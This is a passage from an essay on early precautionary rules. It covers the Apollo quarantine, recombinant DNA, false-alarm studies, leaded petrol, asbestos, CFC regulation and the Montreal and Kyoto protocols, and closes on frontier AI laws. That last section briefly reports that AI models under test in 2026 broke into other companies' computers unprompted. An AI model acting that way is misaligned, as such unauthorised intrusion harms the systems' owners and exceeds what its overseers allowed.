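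Finally, scientists can test the hazard later. Carter notes that no lunar sample contained a deadly organism, which settles whether the material the astronauts brought back was deadly. The laboratory tests of recombinant bacteria were also reassuring, at least about experiments done under the rules. Attempts to clone monkeys have confirmed that cloning is dangerous. Biologists have begun to test whether mirror bacteria could feed themselves, but they have too few results so far to tell whether the danger is real.

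The evidence on whether the rules prevented harm differs from case to case. The Apollo samples were harmless, the original recombinant DNA experiments were probably much safer than people feared, and the bans on human cloning were probably not the main reason nobody has done it. Reactors can release large amounts of radiation, as Chernobyl did in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, but nobody has worked out how much of the better American record is due to licensing. For blinding lasers and Antarctic mining, there is little evidence about the rules' effects beyond the fact that little has happened.

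That leaves ozone as the only case with strong evidence both that the danger was real and that the rule reduced it, and the Montreal Protocol came after the damage had begun. That timing probably helps explain the evidence, because scientists could check their theory against the damage. If an early rule works perfectly, there is no damage to measure. People who make early rules can therefore expect critics to call the danger a false alarm, sometimes correctly.

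### How common are false alarms?

When the European Environment Agency was preparing its 2001 collection of neglected warnings, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution. They received none that they considered suitable, although critics often say that precaution leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then went looking for them. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as a false alarm. To count as genuine, a case had to meet two criteria:

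1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which the researchers set at 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk.

They relied first on international scientific panels such as those of the WHO, then on national bodies, and on individual journal articles only when there was no official review. Hansen and Tickner later published the full list, which breaks down as follows:

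| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The most expensive of the four genuine false alarms was the American response to swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain sickened twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It was similar to the strain that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. David Sencer, who had chaired the committee on the Apollo quarantine and ran the Center for Disease Control, recommended making enough vaccine for the whole country, and President Ford agreed. An adviser suggested storing the vaccine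 until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

The vaccination programme had reached about 40 million people when the centre suspended it over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The flu that the vaccine was meant to prevent did not return.

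The other three did less damage:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided on extra corn planting because it expected a fungal blight to ruin much of the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but was much milder, probably because the weather had changed.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not have that effect in people.
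- In 1968 the FDA withdrew permission to sell irradiated bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It was slow to approve irradiation for other foods, and later reviews found them safe for consumers.

Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He accused them, among other things, of treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could produce a short list of false alarms no matter how many there had been. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they think the main result would still hold.

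Cox's objection is good, and some of the individual verdicts support it. The researchers class acid rain as a real risk because it harmed some sensitive high-altitude forests, although the government programme they cite found no known harm to most forests. By that standard, a precaution against a small, greatly exaggerated danger would not count as a false alarm. The verdict that nuclear power was not a false alarm is odder, because it rests partly on reactors being expensive to build, which has nothing to do with whether people overestimated the danger of accidents.

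The second criterion is also very hard to meet because it requires evidence of safety, which scientists can rarely supply. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had at that point classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, more than the 28 real risks.

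The list is also a poor guide to how often early rules are false alarms. Two of the four genuine cases, the vaccinations and the extra corn, did not restrict a technology. Because the researchers started from cases that critics had complained about, they missed precautions that nobody had criticized. The Apollo quarantine easily meets both of their criteria but is not among the 88.

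## Do vivid warnings and few actors explain early rules?

Experts gave a frightening warning before most of the early rules, and in many cases only a few laboratories, companies or armies could do what the experts feared. We can't conclude from these cases alone that vivid warnings and small numbers of actors produce early rules, because technologies that didn't get early rules may have had the same features.

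Suppose scientists give vivid warnings about 90 out of 100 new technologies, and governments respond to ten of those warnings with early rules. A researcher who studied only those ten cases would find a vivid warning every time and would miss the 80 warnings that governments ignored.

A condition is necessary if early rules never appear without it, and sufficient if an early rule always follows when it is present. One clear exception disproves either claim, so ten cases can rule out many such claims, but they can prove very little. Even if all ten early rules shared some feature, about a quarter of early rules in general could lack it, because ten in a row would still have the feature by chance about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testing whether a condition is sufficient also requires cases in which experts gave a warning and no early rule followed.

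### Warnings that governments ignored

The best source of such cases is the 2001 collection *Late lessons from early warnings*. A second volume in 2013 added 20 more case studies, according to PreventionWeb's *The cost of ignoring the warning signs*. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter of the first volume, finds that effective action usually came years or decades after a hazard was identified, and sometimes more than a century later. Often the information existed, but decision-makers received it too late or discounted it.

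In *Asbestos*, Gee and Greenberg describe how Britain took 33 years to make its first rules on asbestos dust after the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported the danger in 1898. In 1906 a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Nobody checked the story. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. In 1930 a British study found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, and dust regulations followed in 1931.

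Another case is diethylstilboestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Trial results from 1953 showed that it did not work for certain groups of women and could be harmful. Governments banned this use only 20 to 30 years later, after some of the patients' daughters had developed a rare cancer.

The collection is biased in the opposite direction from a list of successes. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that every case in the first volume is a hazard that authorities had wrongly treated as harmless. Comparing the two lists can show whether a condition is more common among early rules than among ignored warnings, but not how often warnings lead to rules.

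### Leaded petrol

Most of the asbestos warnings described people who were already ill. Leaded petrol is a closer match for the cases with early rules because the first warnings about it came before it went on sale.

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* traces the government's response through official letters. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The director of the division that would have investigated objected that a study might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether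 there was a risk. The Surgeon General asked the industry instead. Thomas Midgley, who had led the research, replied that there were no experimental data but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Sales began in February 1923, less than four months after Clark's letter.

General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey controlled the additive through a joint company, the Ethyl Corporation. In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers who made it at Standard's plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Newspapers called the substance "looney gas". Workers had also died at DuPont and General Motors plants. A critic in 1925 counted 11 deaths in all, but the figures in *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) add up to at least 19. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and New York City's ban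 lasted more than three years.

The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the federal Bureau of Mines announced that animal experiments had found little danger to the public. General Motors had paid for the experiments, and Ethyl had the right to approve any paper before publication.

On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General held a hearing on leaded petrol in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, pointed out that officials might control conditions in a factory but not across the whole country. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The companies also maintained that nothing else would work, and Kovarik shows they knew this was false.

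Most of the health experts there did not support a ban. The president of the American Public Health Association saw nothing in the statistics of large cities to justify one. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. Few people knew that Ethyl was paying him as a consultant. His argument was also bad, because nobody expected slow poisoning to show up that quickly.

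Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. After seven months and a study of 252 men, the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the government regulated the fuel's sale and use. It warned that wider use might prove more dangerous and urged the government to continue the research. The government did not regulate the fuel or continue the research. Instead, Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* reports that the Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, which Ethyl voluntarily accepted. For the next 40 years the industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

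The US federal government set its first binding health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973, when American cars were emitting about 200,000 tons of lead a year. Leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986 and is no longer sold as ordinary car fuel anywhere. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* calls leaded petrol a catastrophe that impaired the intelligence and behaviour of millions of children.

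### What marks a warning that people heed?

On paper, the warning about leaded petrol was at least as good as the ones that led to early rules.

| Warning | Who gave it | Picture of the harm | Numbers | Did experts agree? | Early rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor accidents, from 1947 | The government's own advisers | Radioactive material over a city | None at first | Broadly | Yes |
| Lunar microbes, 1962–64 | Biologists outside NASA | A devastating epidemic | Only NASA's reassuring ones | No, most thought the Moon sterile | Yes |
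| Recombinant DNA, 1973–74 | The researchers themselves | Gut bacteria that spread cancer | None | No, but most accepted a pause | Yes |
| CFCs, 1974 | University chemists | Ozone loss and skin cancer | Forecasts of ozone loss | No | Only for aerosols |
| Leaded petrol, 1922–25 | University scientists and doctors | Slow poisoning of whole cities | Tons of lead | No | No |
| Asbestos, 1898–1930 | Factory inspectors and doctors | Jagged dust in workers' lungs | From 1930 | Increasingly | No |

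Putting numbers in a warning does not seem to determine whether rules come early. Paul Berg's letter on recombinant DNA gave no probability of disaster. In July 1925 Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, calculated that cars would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country's streets if sales reached the 15 billion gallons that Standard Oil officials expected in the next year. Her calculation implied a realistic dose of about three grams a gallon. By the early 1970s the actual tonnage was four times her figure.

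Expert agreement about a danger is neither necessary nor sufficient for early rules. NASA built its quarantine laboratory although most scientists thought the Moon was sterile. In the late 1960s, a British expert committee led by Michael Swann warned that routine use of antibiotics on farms could make bacteria resistant, and it foresaw many of the problems that followed. Its advice was influential at first, but governments later weakened it, and nobody properly followed up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s.

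Insiders have an advantage over outsiders because they can stop their own work. Berg did, and so did some of the biologists who had hoped to build mirror bacteria. But the warnings about CFCs came from chemists who did not make them, and the worries about contamination from Moon missions came from biologists outside NASA.

The effect of vivid warnings is harder to judge. Straitjackets and hallucinations made leaded petrol front-page news, but they drew attention to factory accidents, which the companies blamed on careless workers and could reduce with better equipment. Henderson and Hamilton feared a slow poisoning with no single dramatic event. A disaster can therefore draw attention to the wrong danger. Without the deaths at Bayway, there might have been no hearing, but if one had been held, it might have focused more on children breathing dust.

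Slow harms give companies another defence. Asbestos cancers appear decades after people breathe the dust, so each study measures the effects of past working conditions. The industry could reply that conditions had improved, and for many years nobody could prove otherwise.

The best marker of early rules is probably whether developers had to show safety or the government had to show harm. NASA had to plan a quarantine because its staff could not rule out life on the Moon. Applicants for a reactor licence had to give reasonable assurance of safety. In 1925 Henderson wanted the same standard for tetraethyl lead, but most of his colleagues thought the government should have evidence of harm to the public before acting.

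This is partly circular, because officials who put the burden of proof on a company have already taken the warning seriously. But sometimes the burden was in place before the warning. The quarantine law NASA faced, for example, would have applied no matter how persuasive the biologists were.

### Few producers, few countries, few laboratories

Leaded petrol had the most concentrated industry of these cases, which is one meaning of "few actors", and this concentration made agreement easier. One company's decision in 1925 halted production for more than nine months without a national law, which would have been almost impossible with hundreds of independent manufacturers.

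Having few companies in an industry also made it easier for them to organise against rules. Ethyl's owners stood to gain most of the profit from leaded petrol, so they had reason to pay for its defence. They funded a laboratory under Robert Kehoe, who was also Ethyl's medical director, and the laboratory dominated research on lead until the 1960s. After the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence in 1965 that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors, he lost his research funding, and oil industry figures on his university's board pressed for his dismissal. The millions of people breathing lead had no comparable organisation. CFC makers were similarly well placed to influence the European position on ozone.

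The number of actors also depends on which stage of the supply chain one counts. Ethyl was a single supplier, but by late 1924 more than 10,000 filling stations and garages sold its product. Britain had a few large asbestos manufacturers, and the 1931 regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process. The regulations didn't cover insulation installers, who faced greater risks.

For treaties, the number that matters is usually how many countries are able to do what the treaty bans. The gas ban failed even though few armies could have fought a gas war in 1915. With so few rivals, one country's attack was enough to lead the others to use gas too.

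Having few laboratories made the biggest difference in 1974, when the scientists who could do the experiments largely knew each other and kept to Berg's voluntary moratorium. Such restraint works badly when one person can cause the harm alone, as He Jiankui showed. In that case, it is more useful to count the people who could do the work than those already doing it.

### Who could say no?

Some of the apparent effect of having few actors comes from a body having power over them. NASA was a single organisation, but it changed its plans only after the Public Health Service brought up its quarantine powers. The NIH guidelines reached thousands of scientists through their grants.

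Leaded petrol fits this pattern too. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) recall drafting the 1973 limit as employees of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They write that before 1970 no federal agency had a clear mandate and authority to protect the public from environmental hazards. In 1925 the Public Health Service could do little more than hold a hearing and recommend a limit. Cities and states could ban sales, and several did, but only after the deaths at Bayway.

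The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the EPA authority to regulate fuel, and the agency proposed a limit on lead in February 1972. The industry was still concentrated and hostile. Ethyl and DuPont sued, but an appeals court upheld the rule in 1976, reasoning that regulation under the act "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

Other things had changed besides the new authority. Patterson's research had appeared, the environmental movement had grown, and lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet other pollution standards. An environmental group had also won a court order that gave the EPA 30 days to decide. Bridbord and Hanson worked for the agency and may overrate its importance. Still, the limit could hardly have come in 1973 without an agency that had the power to set it.

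By the late 1930s Ethyl's additive was in at least 70% of American petrol, which gave the company power over much of the market. It used that power to protect its sales, refusing to let dealers wholesale the additive if they cut prices or sold fuels blended with alcohol.

Asbestos shows that a point of control is not enough. Lucy Deane, who warned about the dust, worked for the government department that inspected factories, the body best placed to act on her warning. Even after Britain regulated the dust, inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

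### The cases side by side

The table below lists the ten early rules and five cases in which a hazard went largely unregulated for years after experts had evidence of it. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Case | Concrete expert warning | Few actors | Point of control when the warning came |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early rules** | | | |
| Reactor licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes, federal ownership |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Yes | Only at first | Yes, research grants |
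| Apollo quarantine | Yes | Yes, one agency | Yes, quarantine law |
| American aerosol ban | Yes | Yes, few CFC makers | Yes, product regulators |
| American funding ban on mirror organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes, research grants |
| China's guidelines on edited embryos | Partly | No | Weak |
| European protocol on human cloning | Partly | Yes, few able laboratories | In some countries |
| Gas declaration | No | Yes, few armies | No |
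| Blinding laser protocol | Yes | Yes, few makers | No |
| Antarctic mining ban | Partly | Yes, few voting states | No |
| **Late or no rule** | | | |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Yes, one supplier | No federal one |
| Asbestos in Britain | Yes | Few large makers, many users | Yes, factory inspectors |
| DES in pregnancy | No, little-noticed trial results | No | Yes, drug regulators |
| Antibiotics on farms | Yes | No | Divided |
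| American CFC uses other than aerosols | Yes | Yes, few CFC makers | Yes, product regulators |

A vivid warning is not enough to produce early rules. It is probably not necessary either, since governments banned gas shells before anyone had built a practical one. Most of the failures are in the table because somebody gave a warning, so the table can't show whether warnings help.

Eight of the ten early rules were made where there were few actors, while only two of the five failures clearly had few actors. This is some evidence that having few actors helps, but changing one or two entries would weaken it considerably. The counts don't support a point of control any more strongly, since it was clearly present in five of the early rules and three of the failures. Changes over time within the same case are better evidence for it. The number of actors barely changed at NASA in 1965 or in the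 lead industry around 1970, yet rules followed soon after someone used or gained the power to impose them.

Having few actors and having a strong point of control may partly substitute for each other. Inside one country, an official with the right power can impose a rule on thousands of people. Between countries there is usually no such official, so governments have to agree among themselves, which is easier when only a few need to agree. Every early rule in the table had either few actors or a strong point of control, except China's guidelines, which He Jiankui broke. This claim fits all ten cases, but it needs testing on others because a pattern that fits ten cases is easy to find after seeing them.

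Even all three conditions together are not enough to produce early rules. In the 1970s, American officials had the same warning about CFCs in refrigerators as about CFCs in spray cans, and dealt with the same few manufacturers. They banned CFCs in most spray cans but not in refrigerators, and the most obvious difference between the two uses was how much it would cost to do without CFCs.

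## How much do cheap precaution and available substitutes matter?

The American ban on CFCs probably covered spray cans but not refrigerators because only spray cans had a cheap substitute. Economists have a simple formula for deciding whether a precaution is worth its cost. It is useful for judging policies but bad for predicting which ones governments adopt, because the people who pay for a precaution are often not the people it protects.

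### When does a precaution pay?

A precaution is worth taking if

C < p × L

where C is its cost, p is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the loss if the harm happens. American lawyers know this as the Hand formula, after a judge who used it in 1947 in a case about a barge that broke loose.

Suppose a solvent has a 5% chance of poisoning a region's groundwater, which would do $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $10 billion, or $500 million, so a ban that removes the danger completely is worth it if it costs $200 million but not if it costs $800 million. If the ban only cuts the probability from 5% to 4%, it saves $100 million in expected damage, and even $200 million is too much to pay.

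The formula helps much less when the probability is a guess. Congress paid $8.1 million to build the Apollo quarantine laboratory. George Mueller of NASA first put the chance of bringing back deadly material at one in a hundred million and later at one in a billion, but nobody had much evidence for either estimate. With the first estimate and a perfect quarantine, the building was worth its cost only if an outbreak would have done more than $810 trillion of damage. At $3 million a life, a value American officials used in the 1980s, that is 270 million deaths, ignoring inflation. The second estimate raises the threshold to 2.7 billion deaths, about three-quarters of everyone then alive.

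A bigger problem for predicting politics is that the formula adds up everyone's costs and benefits as if they belonged to one person. Suppose three companies make the solvent and 50 million people drink the water. The $200 million ban costs the companies $150 million in lost profits and residents $50 million in higher prices.

| | Companies | Residents | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the ban | $150 million | $50 million | $200 million |
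| Expected damage avoided | $0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| Net result | −$150 million | +$450 million | +$300 million |
| Net result if the companies sell an expensive substitute | +$50 million | +$250 million | +$300 million |

Without a substitute, the ban costs each company $50 million and each resident gains $9. The companies will hire lobbyists, and very few residents will write a letter. In the last row, the companies own the patents on a substitute and make an extra $200 million by charging residents more for it. They therefore want the ban, although its total benefit to society is the same.

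### How DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The company promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile it asked for a delay of two or three years, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 people.

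DuPont's customers began to give up CFCs before the federal ban. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The ban then left American producers with more factories than they needed. For over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation, and they lost about 20% of the world market while European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

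By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The pressure to find alternatives then eased, as new reports from the National Academy of Sciences lowered the estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration showed little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Richard Heckert, who later chaired the company, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

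The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began modelling what would happen if CFC production kept growing. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. In September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

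DuPont also had commercial reasons to support restrictions on CFCs. The main CFCs had become a bulk product with thin profits. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, although the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) later assumed only two to three times. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so only a few large companies could compete. Customers could afford the higher price because the CFCs in a refrigerator were a small part of its cost, but they had no reason to pay it while CFCs were still on sale. DuPont therefore needed governments to restrict CFCs, preferably everywhere at once, so that European rivals could not take its customers again.

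DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while the Environmental Protection Agency and environmental groups wanted ten. But in March 1988, less than a week after the Ozone Trends Panel blamed CFCs for the ozone hole, the company pledged to stop making them. An official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that science alone drove the decision, because DuPont had already concluded in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. One vice-president had also urged his colleagues to announce first and get most of the credit.

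DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies cleaned their circuit boards with water-based solutions, or redesigned production so the boards needed no cleaning, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits CFC producers made from scarcity and restricted some substitutes that also harmed the ozone layer.

### What the treaty would cost America

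American officials expected the Montreal Protocol to be very cheap for what it would achieve. In May 1987, four months before the signing, Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers estimated its costs and benefits in a one-page memo, *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore 1987). He estimated that a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent 992,900 skin cancer deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075. It would cost at most $13 billion, and the benefits would be about 100 times the cost. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives and also looked worthwhile, though by a much smaller margin. Even the industry estimated that a freeze would cost only about $1 billion by 2000.

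At the time, EPA favoured strict limits and the White House budget office opposed them. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) quotes a senior participant who called the council's analysis "a major break" in that dispute.

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) later compared several policies in much more detail. These are its estimates for the United States up to 2075, in 1985 dollars:

| Policy | Benefits | Costs |
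|---|---|---|
| International freeze on CFCs | $3,314 billion | $7 billion |
| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

The freeze provided 93% of the treaty's benefits for a third of its cost. The last row matters most for politics because it means the country would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country did.

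Nearly all the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, which EPA valued at $3 million each. EPA also assumed that CFC use would otherwise keep growing until 2050, and it discounted future benefits at only 2% a year, which gave them a lot of weight. At 6%, the value of the deaths avoided was still about 12 times the costs. The estimates would have to be very wrong for the treaty's costs to exceed its benefits. But EPA finished the analysis in August 1988, after the United States had ratified the treaty, so the final numbers cannot be why it signed. Moore's memo is better evidence of what officials believed beforehand.

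Some cost estimates were higher. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, put the cost of a complete phase-out by 1996 at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning. That policy was much stricter than the one governments had agreed to in 1987. Even the top of the range is less than 3% of the benefits EPA had estimated for the weaker treaty.

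### Why Kyoto went differently

Ten years after Montreal, governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Sunstein argues that a rough sense of domestic costs and benefits explains both decisions. His estimates for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

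| Estimate for the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefits of acting alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |

Senate votes fit the pattern, though Sunstein does not suggest that senators studied such tables. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action on ozone. In 1997 it voted unanimously against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or impose no limits on developing countries.

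Two treaties are very little evidence for a general theory, but other governments' behaviour supports this one. Britain resisted cuts in CFCs, which one of its largest companies exported, but later supported Kyoto, where it accepted an 8% cut in emissions that had already fallen by 5%. Russia promised to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level when economic collapse had already reduced them by 30%. Many of the countries that joined Kyoto had promised to give up very little.

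The figures for Kyoto are much less certain than those for Montreal. Sunstein acknowledges that a lower discount rate would greatly increase the benefits of cutting greenhouse gases. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, thought the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts as cheaply as possible. Kyoto's low value also partly reflects the treaty itself, which Nordhaus and Boyer expected to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, so it does not imply a low value for preventing climate change.

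In a reply to Sunstein, Magraw (2008) objects that the comparison between ozone depletion and climate change underestimates how many more activities cause the latter. The criticism is fair, but it mostly strengthens the case that cost matters, because a few companies made CFCs for a limited range of products, whereas greenhouse gases come from most of the economy. Orszag and Dinan (2008) add that a cheaper way of cutting emissions would probably do little to change which countries benefit.

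However, a treaty can change who pays. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, agrees that the starting conditions for protecting ozone were unusually favourable, partly because the makers of CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. But he thinks the task looks easy only in hindsight. Rich countries set up a fund to cover poor countries' costs under the Montreal Protocol, and had paid in $2.27 billion by July 2007. The treaty also made staying out expensive by banning trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. The threat was enough, so governments never had to impose the ban. The Kyoto Protocol had no comparable penalty, and Canada, which had ratified it, was 30% over its target in 2005.

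### Which came first, the substitute or the rule?

The history of CFCs contains evidence that substitutes make rules possible, and also that the expectation of rules produces substitutes. Governments may have to wait for chemists to develop substitutes if the first is true, but waiting is the wrong policy if the second is.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that substitutes came before regulation. DuPont identified HFC-134a, which later became the leading replacement for CFCs, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, seven years before the treaty. The aerosol ban also supports this, since other propellants were already on the market. In 1986 the industry conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years, which made a phase-out much easier to defend.

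In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) finds that the Montreal Protocol increased science and innovation on alternatives to CFCs. The evidence is a rise in patents and scientific articles that mention the replacement molecules. According to Dugoua's summary, almost all of the innovation on substitutes came after the treaty.

The dates fit together better than the two arguments do:

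| Period | Pressure for regulation | Work on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–80 | First warning, then the aerosol ban | DuPont searches and identifies several candidates |
| Early 1980s | Pressure recedes | DuPont stops funding the research |
| 1986–87 | Pressure returns and governments sign the treaty | Industry says substitutes are about five years away |
| From 1988 | Governments move to a full phase-out | DuPont speeds up development, and electronics companies find their own methods |

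Much of the disagreement is about what "available" means. In 1980 DuPont had a patent on a process but no product that customers would buy while CFCs were legal. The patents and articles in Dugoua's study are a good measure of the later work of turning candidates into products. But in 1987 officials needed only good reason to think that companies could make those products. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted in Dialogue Earth, wrote that in many people's minds "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation".

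The expectation of rules was probably the stronger influence. The 1976 discovery came two years after the first warning, when officials were already preparing to restrict aerosols. The pause in the early 1980s is better evidence, because the chemistry had not become any harder, but regulation had become less likely, and without it anything more expensive than a CFC would be harder to sell.

An expected rule can also delay substitutes if officials design it badly. EPA planned to give existing producers quotas for the CFCs they could still make. Scarcity would raise prices, and customers would pay producers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000. Producers could then profit from keeping substitutes off the market. Under EPA's most pessimistic assumptions, a two-year delay would bring them more than $10 billion extra. EPA suggested adding a fee to remove this incentive.

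### What other precautions cost

Most early rules required people to give up little at the time. What they gave up is often easier to describe than to put in dollars.

| Precaution | What people gave up | What they could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | Time, and money for safety equipment | Build containment instead of buying hundreds of square miles of land |
| Recombinant DNA pause | About seven months on two types of experiment | Other experiments |
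| Apollo quarantine | $8.1 million for the building, three weeks of the astronauts' time and some Moon rock | Nothing comparable |
| Cloning bans | A dangerous way to have a child | Other fertility treatment |
| Blinding laser protocol | A few weapon programmes | Dazzle the enemy temporarily |
| Antarctic mining ban | Minerals that would have been very expensive to extract | Mine elsewhere |
| Funding ban on mirror organisms | Grants for a distant goal | Make mirror molecules chemically |
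| Gas declaration | Very little in 1899, perhaps a breakthrough in 1915 | Ordinary shells |
| A ban on leaded petrol in 1925 | The Ethyl Corporation's main product | Blend petrol with alcohol |

The aerosol ban is a partial exception, since it was cheap for deodorant makers but not for DuPont. Costs were also low partly because of how people wrote the rules. Diplomats left dazzling lasers out of the laser protocol, and American officials left refrigerators out of the CFC ban. Cost seems to affect both whether a rule exists and how much it covers.

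Cloning is an especially clear example because the same technique had two uses. Governments readily opposed cloning babies, which almost nobody wanted, but could not agree about cloning embryos for research, which could lead to new medical treatments.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was short, but the guidelines that followed delayed some biologists for much longer. Some experiments with animal viruses may have had to wait more than four years, until the NIH began relaxing its containment requirements at the end of 1978. The moratorium was probably easier to accept because everyone stopped at once, so nobody lost a discovery to a rival who kept going.

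Leaded petrol went on sale even though alcohol was a cheap substitute for the lead. Ethyl and its owners would have lost money from a switch, and other companies would have sold the replacement. When the EPA reviewed its own cost-benefit analyses, it found that the largest gain, $6.7 billion, came from a recommendation to eliminate lead from motor fuel. DuPont went to court against limits on lead in petrol in the 1970s, but a decade later it supported limits on CFCs, whose replacements it expected to sell.

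A rule can also become harder to keep after people have agreed to it. Governments gave up gas shells when no army had a practical one, but by 1915 German generals thought gas might break a stalemate. Deadlines can also make precautions harder to take. The reactor near Detroit already had a planned opening date, and the Atomic Energy Commission let construction start before anyone had settled the safety questions.

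Apollo had the firmest deadline, the end of the decade. The quarantine building took roughly 0.03% of the programme's budget of about $25 billion, and Congress approved it without much trouble. NASA was much less willing to add weight, lose time or endanger the crew, so it left the capsule's vent unfiltered and opened the hatch at sea. Stopping the mission over these leaks would have cost far more than any laboratory.

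## Are the frontier AI laws of 2023 to 2026 early rules?

Most laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, aim to prevent a very large harm, such as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. No model is known to have caused harm on that scale, so by that standard the laws are early. But in 2026, models under test broke into other companies' computers without being asked to. If the laws are judged against that harm instead, only some of them are early.

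### From Washington to the states

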